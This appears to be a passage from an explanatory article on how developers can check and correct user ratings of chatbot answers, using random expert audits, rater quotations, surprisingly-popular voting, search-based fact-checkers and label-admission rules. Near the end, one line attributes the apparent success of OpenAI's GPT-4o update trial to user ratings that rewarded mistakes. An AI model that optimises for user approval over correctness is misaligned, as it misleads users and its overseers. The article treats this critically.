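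The researchers say that a developer can get the necessary figures from a product's own counts of thumbs up and thumbs down. Their shortcut assumes that half of the answers are good, so the ratio of voting rates equals thumbs down divided by thumbs up. With that ratio, the formula above gives an estimate of 50% whatever the counts. They allow a wide range around their assumptions for this reason, but the figures still contain no independent information about quality.

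Developers can get more dependable outside information by having people review a random sample of conversations, including those without a vote. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing such a sample with the corrected estimate. A developer could also ask randomly chosen users for a rating, but some will ignore the request, and those who answer may also be unrepresentative. Either sample can be small because it is used to measure how voters differ from everyone else, not to replace their votes.

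## How can a rating be checked when most raters are not experts?

Comparing raters with one another can't reveal a mistake that most of them make. Jain and colleagues paid raters to check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. If all the sentences had been equally hard and the raters' errors independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Methods such as Dawid–Skene don't solve this problem because they also rely on comparing raters, so a developer needs evidence other than the raters' verdicts.

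### Asking raters to quote their evidence

Raters who must quote a passage to support their rating have to at least look at the passage. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested this requirement in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged whether 700 web pages were relevant to a search. Some gave only a rating, while others also copied two or three supporting sentences from the page. In a third version, reviewers saw one worker's rating and quotation and either confirmed or changed the rating. The researchers compared the results with existing judgments from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search engines.

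| Task | Workers per page | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 1 | 65% |
| Rating with quotation | 1 | 80% |
| Rating with quotation, then one reviewer | 2 | 85% |
| Rating only | 5 | 86% |
| Rating with quotation | 5 | 92% |
| Rating with quotation, unusual quotations removed | 5 | 96% |
| Rating with quotation, then four reviewers | 5 | 96% |

The rise from 65% to 80% did not depend on anyone reading the quotations. The researchers suggest that having to provide a quotation makes workers think more carefully, and that inventing a plausible one is as much work as doing the task honestly. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took 29 seconds per page with a quotation and 27 without.

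The paper says the reviewer corrected 82% of the first workers' errors without introducing new ones. That would make 96% of the final ratings correct, which matches the accuracy with four reviewers. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, so a developer shouldn't expect a single reviewer to correct that many errors.

Quotations therefore made the ratings more accurate, but in this task raters only had to read carefully to see whether a page was relevant. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), a longer article by the same researchers, reports similar benefits, also for relevance judgments. Neither study shows that quoting helps when a rater lacks the knowledge to spot a mistake.

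In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), crowdworkers judged whether statements about Covid-19 were true and justified their verdicts using a web page. About 48% of the justifications contained only text copied from the page, and 42% contained only the worker's own words. Workers who wrote in their own words tended to make fewer errors. This may only mean that better workers write more, and workers today could have a chatbot write their justifications.

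A program can easily check that a quotation appears in the source, but checking that it supports the rating is harder. Someone who approves "6,961 m" as the answer to a question about the length of Aconcagua's mountain range can quote the source's true statement that the mountain is 6,961 metres high. If several raters make this mistake, they will probably all copy the same words. The filter that raised accuracy from 92% to 96% would then keep their ratings, because it keeps those whose quotations resemble another worker's. A person or a model has to compare the quotation with the question to catch the mistake.

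Raters also can't quote missing information. For example, a rater who rejects the passage on care homes because it doesn't cover students has no sentence to copy. McDonnell and colleagues let workers type a fixed phrase when the page had no text to support their judgment, which happened in about 10% of cases. A quotation can also support a wrong answer if the source is wrong.

### Auditing a random sample

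Experts can't check every answer, but they can check enough to estimate how far users' ratings are off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). They designed it for scientists who have many cheap predictions and a few trusted measurements. Here the users' ratings take the place of the predictions, and the experts' verdicts are the measurements:

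corrected share = share of all rated answers that users like − (share of audited answers that users like − share of audited answers that experts approve)

Suppose users like 82% of all rated answers. In a random sample that experts also check, users like 80% and experts approve 66%, so users are too generous by 14 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all rated answers is 82 − 14 = 68%. This is slightly higher than the experts' 66% because users liked the answers in the sample a little less than the rest.

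The size of the audit largely determines how precise the estimate is. If n is the number of audited answers and N the number of all rated answers, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (user rating − expert verdict) / n + variance of user ratings / N)

In the example, suppose users liked 18% of the audited answers that experts rejected, and disliked 4% that experts approved. (Both percentages are shares of the whole audit.) If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the variance of the difference is 0.22 − 0.14² = 0.20. With 50,000 user ratings, the margins are:

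| Audited answers | Margin with user ratings and audit | Margin with audit alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.8 points | ±9.3 points |
| 400 | ±4.4 points | ±4.6 points |
| 1,600 | ±2.2 points | ±2.3 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many expert verdicts. Collecting millions more user ratings would barely change it.

The user ratings add so little here because they are poor predictors of the experts' verdicts. If users and experts disagreed on 34% of answers instead of 22%, with the same difference of 14 points, the margin with 400 audited answers would be ±5.6 points, and the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the user ratings. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by weighting the predictions by how informative they are.

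A language model's verdicts could replace the users' ratings in the formula, but they can save only a limited amount of expert work. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt show that if the judge model is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

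The correction is valid even if the ratings are bad, but only if the developer draws and uses the audit properly. An audit of answers that users complained about would not show how often they like wrong ones. A random sample of rated answers avoids this problem, though it doesn't cover unrated answers. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the predictions must be independent of the audited data. Users' clicks normally meet this condition, but a reward model's predictions don't if it was trained on the audited answers. The standard formula also assumes that the developer doesn't use earlier results to choose which answers to audit next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that allow the developer to do so.

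A small random audit may contain few examples of a rare error. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which discusses data labelled by language models, recommends checking both the items a model has flagged and those it has not, especially where missed cases are likely. A developer could similarly audit extra answers about medicines, as long as it gives them less weight in the calculation to correct for the oversampling.

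Correcting the average approval rate does not correct individual ratings. In the example, experts rejected 18 of every 80 answers that users liked, so 22.5% of the thumbs up were wrong. The audit shows roughly how many ratings are wrong, but not which ones. A developer who trains on every thumbs up will therefore train on all the mistakes, even if they know the true approval rate is 68%.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

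People who know that an answer is a common mistake often expect others to give it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy use these expectations in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

In one of their examples, people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most wrongly say yes and expect almost everyone to agree. Those who say no expect to be in the minority, presumably because they know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people don't know this. "No" gets fewer votes than "yes", but more than predicted.

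The same calculation works for ratings. Suppose 65% of raters say an answer is correct, but on average they predict that 80% will. "Wrong" received 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 20%, so the method chooses "wrong".

Suppose 90% of raters would approve the answer if it were correct and 65% if it were wrong. A majority approves the answer in both cases, so majority approval alone doesn't show whether it is correct. Raters know these percentages but can't be sure whether the answer is correct, so they predict an approval rate between the two, such as 80%. Actual approval will be above the average prediction if the answer is correct and below it if the answer is wrong.

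This reasoning requires some raters to have evidence of the truth, and all of them to have a reasonable idea of how others would vote in each situation. Raters must also answer honestly, and there must be enough of them for the percentages to be stable. The method can't discover Harrisburg if nobody in the group has heard of it.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

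The method cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one to use Mechanical Turk workers. For 81% of its questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left the method little chance to overturn the majority. The researchers note that people who find it hard to predict a vote may guess an even split.

In a product, raters who expect most answers to get a thumbs up may predict 80% approval out of habit. A correct but plain answer that only 65% of them like would then look wrong. Prelec and colleagues tested questions with definite answers, so their results don't show how often this would happen with a button that people also use to express taste.

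Raters can also manipulate the outcome through their predictions. Suppose 25 of 100 raters want the wrong answer in the example to be judged correct. If they predict 10% approval and everyone else predicts 80%, the average prediction falls to 62.5%. Actual approval, at 65%, is now higher than predicted, so the method selects "correct". Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this, but a product that relies on unpaid clicks has little to reward raters with.

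The method also needs many people to judge the same answer, so it suits a company's most frequent questions better than ordinary chat logs. Language models cannot easily replace the crowd. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about language models, the surprisingly popular answer is on average less accurate than a majority vote. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had only three models to combine, too few for the original method, so it used an adapted version and treats the results as exploratory.

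*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a related technique called peer prediction to evaluate and train language models without known answers. Unlike a majority vote, it doesn't require most participants to be truthful, and it also works on long answers that no two models would word alike.

### Checking answers against a search

A program that searches the web can check facts that a rater doesn't know. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, looks for sources, selects quotations and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

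The checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, more often than the raters' majority. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for the majority. The researchers therefore used the raters' verdicts on those sentences and the checker's on the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
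| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| Fact-checker | 87.7% |
| Fact-checker, with raters for uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| Fact-checker, with raters who saw its evidence for uncertain sentences | 91.3% |

The improvements from combining the two may be somewhat overstated. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences they used to report accuracy. The raters who saw the evidence also worked later than the others, and some had already taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the difference. In the final round, individual raters' accuracy had risen to 82.7%, and the combination reached 90.3% without raters seeing any evidence.

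Still, the results support having a program check most answers while people focus on those where its confidence is low. When the program helps those people, it should show them its evidence but not its verdict, because wrong verdicts misled raters.

A checker that searches for evidence can still misread it. *HalluHard* (2026) tests whether language models invent facts and sources in long conversations. Its search-based judge rejected a genuine citation of an American court case because it couldn't confirm the page numbers. It also accepted a claim about a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri", although a human reviewer found that the ruling did not contain the legal framework attributed to it. According to the paper, such disagreements involve borderline cases that human annotators also find difficult. A checker may therefore help least with the cases that raters find difficult.

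The checker can also share the answering system's mistakes. If both rely on the same outdated web page, the checker will find good support for a wrong answer. If both use the same language model, they may misread a source in the same way. Judge models often overlook corrections they could not have made themselves, and Dorner and colleagues warn that they can favour their own output. Using a different model and different sources should make shared errors less likely, but expert verdicts are needed to measure how many remain.

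*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that a judge model may be more accurate in some parts of a test set than in others. A checker that does well on average might do badly on tax law, so a developer has to measure its accuracy separately for subjects where mistakes are especially harmful.

### Deciding which ratings to admit

To use ratings as training data, a developer needs a rule that decides which individual ratings to keep. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic provide such a rule for any cheap labels, whether they come from a crowd or a model:

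1. Give every label an uncertainty score.
2. Have experts label a random sample.
3. Use the sample to find the highest uncertainty at which the developer can keep the cheap labels and still be 95% confident that no more than, say, 5% of the whole dataset will be wrong.
4. Keep the cheap labels below that threshold and have experts label everything else.

The researchers tested the rule on labels from models. When GPT-4o labelled three sets of texts for political bias, misinformation or views on global warming, between 19% and 38% of its labels were wrong. With the rule, the error stayed below 5% in at least 95% of runs, but experts had to label between 72% and 86% of the texts. On an easier set of photographs, experts had to label only 40%. A fixed cut-off for the model's uncertainty was less reliable. When the researchers kept every label for which GPT-4o stated an uncertainty below 10%,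 the error was 3% for political bias and 10% for global warming.

The 5% limit applies to the whole dataset, most of which the experts may have labelled. For political bias, Candès and colleagues kept only 14% of GPT-4o's labels. In a bad run, about 4% of the whole dataset was wrong, and all of those errors were among the kept labels, so nearly a third of the kept labels could have been wrong. A developer who can't afford expert labels for the remaining answers and discards them must apply the limit to the kept ratings alone.

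User ratings don't come with an uncertainty score, but other checks can provide one. For example, a thumbs up could count as fairly strong evidence that an answer is correct if the user's quotation supports the answer and a search-based checker also rates it correct with high confidence. If the checker's result contradicts the user's rating, an expert should review the rating, because the user may be right.

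Using several checks helps only if they catch different mistakes. In the audit, 62 of the 80 liked answers were correct and 18 were wrong. If the checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, about 56 correct and 5.4 wrong answers remain, so the share of wrong answers falls from 22.5% to 8.8%.

Suppose the developer adds a quotation check that passes 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If its errors are independent of the checker's, the share of wrong answers falls further, to 4.6%. But if every wrong answer the checker accepted also has a convincing quotation, the second check removes only correct answers, and the share of wrong ones rises to 10.8%.

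The developer therefore has to test the complete rule on expert labels that played no part in setting it. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests judge models in a similar way, using a small set of labelled answers to estimate how often a judge approves good and bad ones. Suppose the rule admits 300 of the held-out ratings and experts find 9 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but with so few examples the true rate could be slightly above 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the developer would have to make the rule stricter or label more examples.

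Training on the admitted ratings may not help even if few of them are wrong, because they may mostly concern easy questions that the system already answers well. The developer can test this by training one version of the system with the admitted ratings and one without, then having experts who don't know which is which judge both versions' answers to new questions. Later user ratings are a poor substitute for the experts' judgments because they can reward the same mistakes that the rule missed. This is much of the reason OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update looked successful.

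The developer also has to repeat the test from time to time, because raters gain practice and checkers change. A threshold set for one group of raters and one version of the checker may be too strict or too lenient for another group or version.
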